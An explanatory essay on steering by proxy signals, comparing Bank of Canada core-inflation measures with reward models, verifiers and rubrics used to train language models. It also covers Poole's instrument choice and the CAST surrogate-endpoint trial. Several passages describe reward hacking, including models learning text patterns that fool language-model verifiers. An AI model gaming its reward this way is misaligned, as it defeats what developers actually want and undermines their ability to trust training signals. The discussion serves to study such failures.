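# Steering by a proxy while the true objective stays fixed

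## Objectives, proxies and instruments

A proxy is a measurable signal that someone steers by in place of the outcome they care about, which is the true objective. Central banks use proxies to set interest rates, and AI developers use them to train models. The true objective often stays fixed while the people in charge change which proxies they watch and how they respond to them.

Steering by a proxy causes problems when the proxy diverges from the true objective. In August 2025, the Bank of Canada's preferred measures of underlying inflation were around 3%, while the total consumer price index had risen by only 1.9% over the year. Similarly, a language model can earn a high score for an answer its developer would reject. Whoever is using the proxy has to judge whether the gap will last, and then whether to correct the proxy, replace it or leave it alone.

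### The control loop

Every control loop has a controller (a person, a committee or a program) and an instrument, which is whatever the controller sets directly. For example, a central bank sets an interest rate, and a developer sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what text the model produces. Moving the instrument changes the world, which changes the values of both the proxy and the true objective. The controller reads the proxy, compares the reading with its target, and moves the instrument again.

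The instrument acts on the true objective, but the controller learns about that objective only through the proxy. This loop works only to the extent that the proxy and the true objective respond to the instrument in the same way. A careful controller therefore runs a second, slower loop, in which it periodically checks the proxy against an audit measure that is closer to the true objective but comes later or takes more resources.

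### Why not steer by the objective itself?

The Bank of Canada's target is 2% headline inflation, the yearly rise in the whole consumer price index, which the Bank also calls total inflation. Statistics Canada publishes this figure every month, but the Bank also closely watches a proxy, core inflation, which removes or down-weights volatile prices. It has called its preferred core measures "an operational guide". In *Underlying inflation*, a speech he gave as a deputy governor of the Bank, Mendes (2025) reported that people often ask him which of the two the Bank targets, and he answered that it targets headline inflation.

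One reason is delay. A change in the interest rate affects borrowing, spending and hiring before it affects prices, and Mendes estimated that the full effect takes up to two years. The Bank therefore sets today's rate to influence inflation in a later year, and this month's inflation figure is useful only to the extent that it helps predict inflation in that year.

Noise makes the delay worse. CityNews' *Inflation unchanged at 3.1% in October* (2026), citing the official release, reported that Canadian gasoline cost 30.9% more in October 2026 than a year before, up from 27.8% in September, even though it had become 2.5% cheaper over the month. The yearly figure rose partly because crude oil had been cheap in October 2025, the month used for comparison. A central bank that raised its interest rate in response would be reacting in part to something that happened a year earlier, and the full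 effect might come after the jump in gasoline prices had dropped out of the yearly comparison. Mendes warned that reacting to temporary movements can add to volatility.

Central banks therefore look for the part of inflation that will last until a rate change takes effect. The Bank of Canada's *Assessing underlying inflation* (2025) calls this part underlying inflation and stresses that no formula yields it. Staff infer it from core measures, from the breadth of price rises across the index and from individual categories of goods and services. Core inflation is thus a proxy for underlying inflation, which the Bank cannot observe and which is itself used as a guide to later headline inflation.

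Developers of language models use proxies mainly because feedback on the true objective is expensive and rare. Suppose the objective is a helpful model, and a training run produces a million answers. One person spending a minute on each answer would need about 16,700 hours to judge them all, which is more than eight years of full-time work. People can therefore judge only a sample. For some answers, such as a long proof or advice that the user will act on next year, a minute of review tells them very little.

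### Training a language model on a reward

A language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and picking one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more probable. A training run repeats this cycle many times.

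For some tasks, a program can supply the reward, for instance by running code against tests. No such program exists for helpfulness, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements on a limited number of outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the outputs that no person reads. *RENEW* (2026), which applies RLHF to learned models of an environment, cites 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues for the technique.

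The judgements are usually choices between two outputs. People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7, and two people will use such a scale differently, but they tend to be more consistent when asked which of two answers is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the main advantage of comparisons, and adds that the labels can also come from expert raters or another AI system.

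Choices are not scores, though, and the training algorithm needs scores. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ replaces it with a score $r_i$ that can take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

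$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If judges prefer answer A to answer B three times in four, the ratio of their strengths is 3 to 1 and their scores differ by ln 3, about 1.1. If judges also prefer B to C three times in four, A scores about 2.2 higher than C, and the formula predicts that judges would choose A over C nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared that pair. The method is useful because it can make such predictions, but its main assumption is that a single scale of scores can account for everybody's choices. This may not hold if judges value different things in an answer.

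To build the reward model, a developer typically takes a language model and adds a small output layer that yields one number. For each human choice, training then lowers the loss

$$-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}),$$

which is small when the reward model puts the chosen answer well above the rejected one. A correct ordering with a difference of 1.1 costs 0.29; the same difference the wrong way round costs 1.39. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on score differences.

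Adding 100 to all of a reward model's scores does not change the differences between them, so the predicted choices stay the same. The data therefore cannot determine a zero point, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour it leads to, rather than treat its raw scores as amounts of value.

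*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points to a further mismatch. The reward model learns to predict which of two outputs a person would choose, but the developer then uses it to train another model. Predicting choices well does not guarantee that it will train the other model well, and the survey notes that the resulting behaviour may be suboptimal. The human choices are also noisy, and they record what judges preferred at the time, which is itself only a proxy for what the developer wanted.

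### Divergence in symbols

Write $V$ for the true objective and $U$ for the proxy. Where the two share a unit, the simplest measure of divergence at time $t$ is

$$D_t = U_t - V_t.$$

In Canada in August 2025, preferred core measures were at about 3% and headline inflation was 1.9%, so $D$ was about +1.1 percentage points. Mendes attributed an important part of this gap to the end of the consumer carbon tax, which had lowered headline inflation for a year. By October 2026, $D$ was negative. Headline inflation was 3.1%, while prices excluding food and energy had risen by 1.8%, according to a bank economist quoted in AM800 CKLW's *Higher gas, grocery prices keep inflation elevated at 3.1% despite relief elsewhere*. With this core measure, which differs from those used for 2025, $D$ was −1.3 percentage points.

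Neither gap proves that the proxy failed. The Bank uses core inflation to judge what headline inflation will be at a horizon $h$, when today's decision will have taken effect, so the fairer comparison is $U_t - V_{t+h}$. Nobody can compute this difference in time to act on it. Even in hindsight it is hard to interpret, because the Bank responded to $U$ in the meantime. If a core reading of 3% prompts a rate rise that brings headline inflation back to 2%, the reading will look like a false alarm.

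With a learned reward the subtraction makes no sense at all, since $U$ has no zero point and no unit in common with helpfulness. Direction can still be compared. Let $a$ be the trained model before a round of training and $b$ the same model after it. The proxy has diverged from the objective if

$$U(b) > U(a) \quad \text{while} \quad V(b) < V(a),$$

so that the score went up and the model got worse. (Reward hacking, in which a model gains a high reward in a way that fails the purpose of the reward, is the best-known route to this result.) As $V$ is out of reach, a developer who wants to check the second inequality has to put an audit measure in its place, such as fresh human judgements on a sample of outputs from both versions.

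### Moving the instrument, re-anchoring, changing the objective

A controller who is unhappy with how things are going can adjust the instrument. The Bank of Canada did so on 28 October 2026, when it raised its interest rate by a quarter point to 2.5%, its first increase in more than three years. *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (Lord, 2026) reported that the Bank's officials feared price pressure from the war in the Middle East would spread. Inflation excluding energy had been only 2.1% in September, so the Bank was plainly not following a core measure mechanically, though such a proxy can still inform its decisions.

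Re-anchoring means changing the proxy, its set point (the value the controller aims for) or its role, so that it again serves the same objective. The Bank did this too, a month after the rate rise. According to the summary in BNN Bloomberg's *Macklem admits Bank of Canada offered mixed messaging on core inflation* (2026), it kept its 2% target and adjusted what it tracks to get there. The mixed messaging that Tiff Macklem, the Bank's governor, admits in the headline shows how easily outsiders mistake a proxy for the objective. Mendes had conceded a year earlier that the label "preferred" may have led markets to rely on certain core measures more than the Bank did.

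Adopting a 3% inflation target would have changed Canada's objective. The Bank of Canada ruled this out while its review was still under way. It listed the review's questions, including how to measure core inflation, and stated that whether 2% is the right target was not one of them.

These acts can be distinguished by what would count as failure afterwards. If headline inflation settles at 3%, the Bank has missed its target, regardless of how it has changed its interest rate or which core measure it now watches. If it had changed the target to 3%, the same outcome would be a success.

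The same acts occur in AI training. Each update of the weights moves the instrument. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model on them is re-anchoring. A developer who wanted a general assistant and now wants a tutor for children has changed the objective. But the test is harder to apply here. A developer might tell its judges to mark down long answers because they were mistaking length for quality, which repairs the proxy, or because it now wants a terser model, which changes the objective. The instruction, the new data and the retrained reward model could be identical in both cases.

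### Aiming at a value and maximising

The two kinds of controller also want different things from a reading. A central bank seeks a particular value. If $u^*$ is the set point, it chooses its instrument so as to make the distance from it small, for instance by minimising

$$(U - u^*)^2.$$

The Bank of Canada's official 2% target is for headline inflation, but the Bank also compares its core measures with that number. The November 2026 joint statement by the Bank and the government gives equal weight to misses above and below the target, as reported in El Balad's *بنك كندا والحكومة يتفقان على الإبقاء على التضخم عند 2%*. The Bank's *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* (2026) describes the objective as a return to target over time, with flexibility about how long that takes.

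Reinforcement learning on a reward has no $u^*$. The training algorithm searches for weights that maximise the expected value of $U$, so a higher score always counts as better. A stopping point could not be derived from the human comparisons either, because each one records only which of two answers a judge preferred, not whether either was good enough.

### What "fixed" means

An objective published as a number is fixed in a fairly exact sense. The Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework* gives a 2% inflation target, the midpoint of a 1% to 3% range, in force from January 2027 to December 2031. Anyone can compare the target with the official index. Changing the target requires an agreement between the Bank and the federal government, which they renew every five years, so it would be hard to change quietly.

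The 2021 agreement between the Bank of Canada and the government, in MNI's *Text of Bank of Canada Mandate Renewal Agreement With Govt*, names the economic and financial well-being of Canadians as the objective of monetary policy and presents low and stable inflation as the best way to serve it. One could therefore treat headline inflation as a proxy for well-being and ask whether it is a good one. Here it counts as the true objective because the Bank and the government have agreed to hold it fixed. In the run-up to the latest renewal, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research institute, observed that the Bank had held no broad discussion of the 2% target and had raised no concern about stabilising headline inflation as its primary objective, though it did want better measures of underlying inflation.

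Even so, the wording around a numerical target can change while the number stays the same. HeadTopics' *Bank of Canada Adjusts Inflation Metrics to Support 2 Per Cent Target*, a summary on a news aggregator, reports that the 2026 agreement drops the earlier reference to maximum sustainable employment. El Balad reported that the Bank intends to keep using the 1–3% range to pursue maximum sustainable employment when conditions warrant, and Lord's account of the Bank's release also mentions room to support a healthy labour market. These reports are compatible if the agreement dropped the phrase but the Bank continued the practice. A reader who counts employment as part of the objective would still want to know whether only the wording changed.

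No official index measures a developer's wish for a helpful model, and the wish has no end date. According to the 2023 survey, the learned reward is a surrogate for a true reward function, and researchers tacitly assume that the true function exists and that maximising either one would lead to the same behaviour. Nobody has written the true function down. Developers' guidelines for their judges capture parts of the intention, but most of it becomes apparent only when somebody compares two answers and finds one better. Calling such an objective fixed means claiming that the developer, on reflection, would give the same verdict on the same pair next year as today. The claim can be true, and a developer can test it a little by showing the same people old pairs again. If the verdicts have changed, the developer still has to decide whether the people see more clearly what they wanted all along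 or now want something else.

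## What makes a signal fit to steer by

A controller with a fixed objective must still choose which signal to steer by. A central bank can choose among dozens of price, money and spending figures, and a developer can score a model's answers with a reward model, a program or a checklist. To be useful, the signal must arrive in time for the decision, respond to the controller's instrument, and predict the true objective. It must also keep predicting the objective once the controller starts steering by it. This last requirement is the hardest to check in advance, because the controller's data usually come from a time when nobody was steering by the signal.

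### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose some background condition $w$ affects both the proxy $U$ and the true objective $V$, and the controller has an instrument $x$:

$$U = w + \beta x, \qquad V = w + \alpha x.$$

While $x$ stays fixed, the proxy and the objective both rise and fall with $w$, so they are perfectly correlated. If the controller then raises $x$ by one unit, the proxy changes by $\beta$ and the objective by $\alpha$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = -1$, every change in $x$ that improves the proxy makes the objective worse. Nobody could have detected this from the earlier data, because $x$ never varied in them.

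The controller needs to know how $U$ and $V$ each respond to the instrument. Observing them together mostly shows how they respond to $w$. To learn how they respond to the instrument, someone has to move it and measure both, or have a model of the system that they trust.

### Fixing the interest rate or fixing the money stock

In the 1960s, economists disagreed about whether a central bank should hold the interest rate or the quantity of money steady. It cannot hold both steady, because the interest rate affects how much money people want to hold. In *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model*, Poole (1970) showed that the better choice depends on where the economy's surprises come from.

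His objective is a desired level of national income, $Y^*$. His model has two equations, which look like this if the signs are written so that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all positive:

$$Y = a_0 - a r + s$$

$$M = b_0 + bY - c r + m$$

In the first, a higher interest rate $r$ lowers spending and so lowers income. In the second, people want to hold more money $M$ when their income is high and less when the interest rate is high. The terms $s$ and $m$ are random shocks to spending and to the demand for money, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$. (Poole lets the shocks be correlated; treating them as independent shortens the algebra.) The central bank sees money and interest rates immediately but learns income only later, so it has to act before it knows either shock. It wants to keep the expected value of $(Y - Y^*)^2$ small.

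If the bank fixes the interest rate at the level that gives $Y^*$ on average, then $Y - Y^* = s$ and the expected loss is $\sigma_s^2$. Shocks to money demand do not add to the loss, since the bank supplies whatever money people want at that rate.

If the bank fixes the money stock instead, a burst of spending raises income and people want more money. There is no more to be had, so the interest rate rises until they are content with what exists, and the higher rate pulls spending back. Solving the two equations gives

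$$Y - Y^* = \frac{c\,s - a\,m}{c + ab}, \qquad \text{expected loss} = \frac{c^2\sigma_s^2 + a^2\sigma_m^2}{(c + ab)^2}.$$

The spending shock now has a smaller effect, because $c/(c+ab)$ is less than one, but the money-demand shock gets through to income. Fixing money is better when its loss is below $\sigma_s^2$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_s^2} < b^2 + \frac{2bc}{a}.$$

With $a = b = c = 1$, the threshold is 3. If spending shocks have a variance of 4 and money-demand shocks a variance of 1, the loss is 4 from fixing the rate and 1.25 from fixing money. With the variances swapped, fixing the rate gives a loss of 1, while the loss from fixing money is still 1.25. Holding money steady works well if money moves mainly because spending has moved. Without shocks, the right interest rate and the right money stock would produce the same result, so the choice between them would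 not matter.

Poole also found a policy that does at least as well as fixing either money or the interest rate. The bank lets the two vary together in a set proportion, which amounts to making the best guess about $s$ from both. In both numerical examples this reduces the loss to 0.8. But the bank has to know more about the economy to do this, and Poole warned that a combination chosen by intuition could do worse than fixing one of the two.

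Poole's condition is exact, but American data barely settled which side of the threshold the United States was on. In *The Inefficiency of Short-Run Monetary Targets for Monetary Policy* (1977), Benjamin Friedman (not Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of money targets) fitted a small model to quarterly data from 1961 to 1976. The standard deviation of quarterly income growth was 0.852% with the interest rate fixed and 0.788% with money fixed, and the second figure assumes that the central bank can hit its money target exactly. A decade later, Fair's *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Macroeconometric Model* found that fixing either one steadied real output about equally well, although fixing money made stock prices and some components of output much more variable.

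### What a money target throws away

Poole assumed that a central bank could set the money stock precisely, but the Federal Reserve of the 1970s could not. It set a short-term interest rate to bring money towards a target, in the hope that income would follow. Money was therefore the kind of proxy that central bankers call an intermediate target. Benjamin Friedman objected to this arrangement in a 1975 paper and developed the objection two years later.

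Suppose the bank has set its rate for the quarter, and after a month the money stock is above plan. In Poole's model, the surprise is

$$M - M^* = b\,s + m.$$

Some of it may come from spending, which the bank should offset, and some from a change in people's wish to hold money, which it should ignore. A bank with a money target raises the rate until money is back on course. Each point on the interest rate lowers money by $ab + c$, so the bank raises the rate by $(M - M^*)/(ab + c)$. A rise of that size would exactly cancel a spending shock of

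$$\frac{a}{ab + c}\,(M - M^*).$$

In effect the bank has guessed that the spending shock was this large. The best guess is a different number:

$$\frac{b\,\sigma_s^2}{b^2\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_m^2}\,(M - M^*).$$

In the two economies of the earlier example, the best guess is 0.8 of the surprise where spending shocks dominate and 0.2 where money-demand shocks do. Under the money target, the bank acts on 0.5 of the surprise in both. The two formulas are certain to agree only if money demand has no shocks and does not respond to the interest rate.

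In his American estimates, Friedman found that a money target implied a response to 0.417 of the surprise when the correct figure was 0.711, so the central bank would have done too little. People hold less money when interest rates are higher, and a rate rise large enough to bring money back to its path is too small to bring income back. He warned that such a small model did not settle the question.

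A money target also leads the central bank to ignore everything else it knows until it next chooses a target. Retail sales, housing starts, bond yields and bank loans might all help it tell a spending boom from a shift in money holding. Friedman found that several financial totals contained information about income that the money figures lacked. Supporters of money targets had dismissed some of these totals because the central bank could not control them, but he pointed out that this was no reason to ignore them. A controller needs an instrument that can move the proxy it aims at, but it can also learn from proxies that the instrument cannot move.

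How much a bank loses in this way is less clear. *The Value of Intermediate Targets in Implementing Monetary Policy* reported that most of the variables it considered held some information about future income or prices, and that none deserved to be singled out as the target. But they usually improved forecasts too little to matter much economically. If that is right, a bank gains less than the theory suggests by watching everything instead of a single target. By 1993 Friedman also accepted that even a formal intermediate target works much like any other piece of information if the central bank reviews its decisions often enough.

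All these calculations take $a$, $b$, $c$ and the variances as given. In a footnote, Friedman acknowledged a challenge from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people change their behaviour when a central bank changes its strategy. The relation between money and income might then shift because the bank started relying on it, an idea now known as Goodhart's law.

### Steering by a forecast of the objective

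A bank that wants to use all its information and still have a single number to aim at can aim at its own forecast. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, proposed this for central banks with an inflation target. In his model, a change in the interest rate takes two years to reach inflation, so the figure to forecast is inflation $\pi$ two years from now. Write $\hat\pi$ for the bank's best forecast of that figure, $\pi^*$ for the target and $e$ for the forecast error. Then

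$$E\left[(\pi - \pi^*)^2\right] = (\hat\pi - \pi^*)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(e).$$

The error comes from shocks that arrive after the decision, and the interest rate cannot reduce it. The bank can make only the first term zero, by setting the rate so that the forecast equals the target. It raises the rate if the forecast is too high and cuts it if the forecast is too low.

Svensson called the central bank's inflation forecast an ideal intermediate target. No other current figure can be more closely correlated with future inflation, because the forecast already uses every figure that helps predict it. This also answers the complaint that intermediate targets discard information. The bank can see the forecast now and can control it better than inflation itself. Money growth would serve equally well only in the rare case where it predicted inflation as accurately as all the evidence together.

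A reading that prompts a rate rise can look like a false alarm afterwards, and in Svensson's model this happens to every predictor. If the bank does its job perfectly, inflation two years later equals the target plus an error $e$ that is uncorrelated with anything the bank knew at the time. In the historical record, output, money and past inflation would then appear to have no power to predict inflation. A weak correlation under a well-run central bank is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is useless. Nor does a strong correlation from before anybody steered by the proxy give good evidence that it is safe.

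The weak point of forecast targeting is that the controller produces the forecast. Svensson thought formal models alone were not enough, and cited evidence that mechanical inflation forecasts for the United States had large errors and often broke down. Staff have to add judgement, and a bank that privately wanted higher inflation could skew that judgement to suit its aim. He therefore wanted central banks to publish their models, assumptions and reasoning, so that outsiders could compare the official forecast with their own.

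Svensson cited work by Michael Woodford showing that if the bank steers directly by outsiders' forecasts, the economy can become unstable, or have several possible outcomes or none. The problem arises when forecasters allow for the bank's response. If they trust the bank to hit 2%, they will forecast 2% whatever is happening, and the bank will see no reason to act. Their forecasts are therefore informative only if the bank relies on other information.

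### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A medical trial that waits for patients to die or fall ill may take years, so researchers would like to measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard for the term. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. With $Z$ for the treatment, $U$ for the surrogate and $V$ for the true endpoint, his criteria come down to four conditions, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists them:

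- $Z$ affects $V$.
- $Z$ affects $U$.
- $V$ depends on $U$.
- Once $U$ is known, $Z$ provides no further information about $V$.

The last condition does most of the work. It requires the surrogate to account for the whole of the treatment's effect, so that two patients with the same surrogate reading face the same risk whether or not they took the drug. When $U$ and $V$ are both yes-or-no outcomes, it implies

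$$P(V \mid Z{=}1) - P(V \mid Z{=}0) = \big[P(V \mid U{=}1) - P(V \mid U{=}0)\big]\big[P(U{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(U{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big].$$

The treatment's effect on the true endpoint $V$ is its effect on the surrogate $U$ multiplied by how much $V$ depends on $U$. If $V$ does depend on $U$, the first bracket on the right is not zero, so the treatment changes $V$ exactly when it changes $U$, as Prentice wanted. But if the surrogate can take many values, a treatment might raise some patients' readings and lower others' so that the effects on $V$ cancel out. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) therefore noted that the conditions match Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no endpoints.

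Researchers need data on the true endpoint from treated patients to verify the last condition, which are the data the surrogate was meant to save them from collecting. A marker can also meet the criteria for one drug but not for another. The 2024 guidance *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

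They do explain very well what went wrong in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many such beats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats. CAST tested whether suppressing them reduces sudden death.

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an entry on Veeva's trial-listing site, reports that 27 clinical centres began assigning patients in June 1987. Each patient first took the drugs without blinding, and the investigators kept only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the active drug or a placebo. The proxy, suppression of extra beats, had therefore already moved in the hoped-for direction in these patients before they were randomised.

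Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5.

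The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989, the month Prentice's paper appeared. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it early too because of excess deaths.

In the notation used earlier, $w$ is the damage to the heart, which plausibly causes both the extra beats and the deaths, and $x$ is the drug. The drug suppressed the extra beats. If that were the only way it affected survival, it should have saved lives or at worst made no difference. Instead it raised the death rate by 4.8 percentage points, so it must have done at least that much harm by some other route, and more if suppression did any good. The correlation between extra beats and death among untreated patients may still have been real. Doctors could use it to identify patients at higher risk, but they also took it as a guide to treatment.

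### Choosing metrics from past experiments

Companies that run websites and apps are better placed than Prentice was, because they may have hundreds of finished experiments. A firm might care whether a change to its product keeps people using it a year later but want to decide after two weeks, so it looks for short-term measures, such as clicks or return visits, to stand in for the long-term one. Even when the firm can measure the long-term outcome directly, a change may affect that outcome too little to detect in a short test. Richardson, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, built proxies for a large recommendation system that were eight times as sensitive as the firm's main metric and consistently moved in the same direction as that metric.

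Tripuraneni, Richardson, D'Amour and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, treat the choice as one of finding weights. Each past experiment had some true effect on every short-term metric and on the long-term outcome. Let $\Lambda$ be the covariance matrix of the short-term effects across experiments, and $\lambda$ the list of their covariances with the long-term effect. A new experiment with $n$ users measures the short-term effects with noise, whose covariance matrix is $\Omega/n$. The weighted sum that correlates best with the true long-term effect has weights proportional to

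$$\left(\Lambda + \frac{\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\lambda.$$

The problem has the same form as choosing an investment portfolio. A metric gets more weight the more closely it moves with the long-term outcome, and less weight the noisier it is. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because $n$ is in the formula.

An invented example shows how much the weights can change with the number of users, $n$. Two unrelated metrics have true effects that each have a variance of 1. Clicks have a covariance of 0.3 with the long-term effect and a noise variance of $100/n$, while return visits have a covariance of 0.8 and a noise variance of $10{,}000/n$. Clicks should get nearly four times the weight of return visits with 1,000 users, but return visits should get more than twice the weight of clicks with 100,000. A firm that used one official metric for all its tests would often use the wrong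 one.

The true effects are unknown, and replacing them with the measured ones brings back the original problem. Suppose a firm runs many experiments in which the change does nothing. By chance, some treatment groups will contain more of the enthusiastic users, who click more and stay longer. The measured effects on clicks and time spent will then be correlated across experiments even though every true effect is zero. Tripuraneni and colleagues remove this noise statistically before they compute the weights. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bias can be severe when effects are small, however many experiments the firm has, and develops estimators that correct for it.

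This approach improves on ordinary correlation because experimenters actually changed the instrument in each experiment. It is still reliable only if the next change resembles the earlier ones. If past experiments mostly altered page layouts, they provide little evidence about autoplay, which could increase viewing time in a way that users come to resent.

### An added reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

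Acting on an extra signal is provably harmless in one case. Reinforcement learning is slow when the reward comes rarely, for instance only when a robot reaches its destination, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called shaping. These added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In a well-known experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for getting closer to its goal and no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

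Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. ("Policy" in their title means a rule for choosing actions.) Let $R$ be the original reward, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward's value. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state of the world. For every move from a state $z$ to a state $z'$, add

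$$F(z, z') = \gamma\,\Phi(z') - \Phi(z).$$

The theorem is that a behaviour is optimal under $R + F$ exactly when it is optimal under $R$.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over the first three steps, discounting each one:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(z_1) - \Phi(z_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(z_2) - \Phi(z_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(z_3) - \Phi(z_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(z_3) - \Phi(z_0).$$

Everything in the middle cancels. After $T$ steps the sum is $\gamma^T\Phi(z_T) - \Phi(z_0)$, and the first term shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows. Whatever the learner does, the additions change its total by $-\Phi(z_0)$, which depends only on where it started. All behaviours from that starting point shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. (If the task can end, the potential has to be zero at the end.)

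If the cyclist's potential is minus its distance from the goal, riding away loses about as much reward as riding back gains, so the cyclist no longer benefits from circling. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any added reward that depends on the move but does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the addition changes the best behaviour. A developer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has to use this form to be sure of leaving the best behaviour unchanged.

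The added reward need not predict the objective. A badly chosen potential may slow learning, and training that stops early may still produce a different policy, but the optimal policy stays the same. This guarantee holds because the true reward is still in the sum. When a developer trains a language model to be helpful, there is only the proxy, with no true reward to add it to. A more limited result still holds. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's scores doesn't change which answer is best, which is why the missing zero point in the Bradley–Terry formula does no harm. A bonus for longer answers can change which answer is best, because it depends on the answer.

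### Reward models, automatic tests and rubrics

Besides learned reward models, developers of language models mainly use rubrics and automatic tests, which run the model's code or compare its final answer with a known one. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "advises the user to see a doctor", which another language model usually checks one by one. All three produce a score within seconds or minutes, which is fast enough for training, but none of them measures whether the advice helped.

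These signals differ more in how easily training can raise them. An automatic test often gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 8%. When all eight fail, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from a training method that compares them with each other. A rubric can give partial credit, and a reward model can nearly always give two answers different scores.

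*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives similar scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores out can do better. The spread depends on which answers the language model tends to give, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work poorly for another.

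When the objective is a correct answer, automatic tests seem to be its most trustworthy predictors, but they still make mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format, and that this matters more as the trained model gets stronger.

Rubrics extend checking to some tasks that no program can score on its own. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) generated a separate checklist for each instruction and scored answers against it with an AI judge and, where possible, small programs. It was the only method compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) found that rubrics also did better on medical questions than a single overall rating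 from a judge. Both results are encouraging, but the benchmarks largely reward following explicit requirements or meeting written criteria, which is what a checklist captures best. A rubric also does not cover faults that its author did not think of.

A reward that predicts well at the start can still become less accurate under optimisation pressure. With learned reward models, researchers call this decline overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with language models trained or prompted to do the same job. On a fixed set of answers, the language models were clearly more accurate because they recognised correct answers in unfamiliar formats. But when the researchers used them as the reward in training, some were easy to fool, and the model being trained found patterns of text that they wrongly marked as correct. The fixed set had contained few such answers because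 no model had yet been trained to maximise their scores.

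## Core inflation as the guide to Canada's inflation target

Central banks also find that a proxy has stopped working well, and they can replace it without changing the objective. Canada has aimed for 2% headline inflation since 1995. Over that time, the Bank of Canada has changed its main measures of core inflation four times, in 2001, 2016, 2022 and 2026. The last change brought back a measure the Bank had retired ten years earlier.

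### Leaving out a fixed list of prices

From 1991 to 2016, the Bank's main core measures left out certain prices, as Mendes recalled in his speech on underlying inflation for the Bank of Canada (2025). The measure it used until 2001 left out food, energy and the effect of changes in indirect taxes, such as sales taxes. The Bank still publishes this measure as CPIXFET.

Food and energy prices often jump and then fall back. A tax change instead moves prices once, which affects the yearly inflation rate for exactly twelve months. When the federal government ended the consumer carbon tax in April 2025, the price index fell by about 0.6%, and yearly inflation was lower by about that much until March 2026.

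Leaving out all food and energy is a crude way to remove volatile prices. It drops restaurant meals, whose prices tend to move slowly, and keeps air fares, which can swing a lot. In 2001 the Bank turned to CPIX, which leaves out the eight components that had been the most volatile. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2026), in *The Bank of Canada's Communication Conundrum*, list them as fruit, vegetables, gasoline, fuel oil, natural gas, mortgage interest, inter-city transportation and tobacco products. CPIX also removes the effect of indirect tax changes on the remaining components. The Bank reasoned that price movements in the eight excluded components would probably be over before a change in its interest rate could affect inflation.

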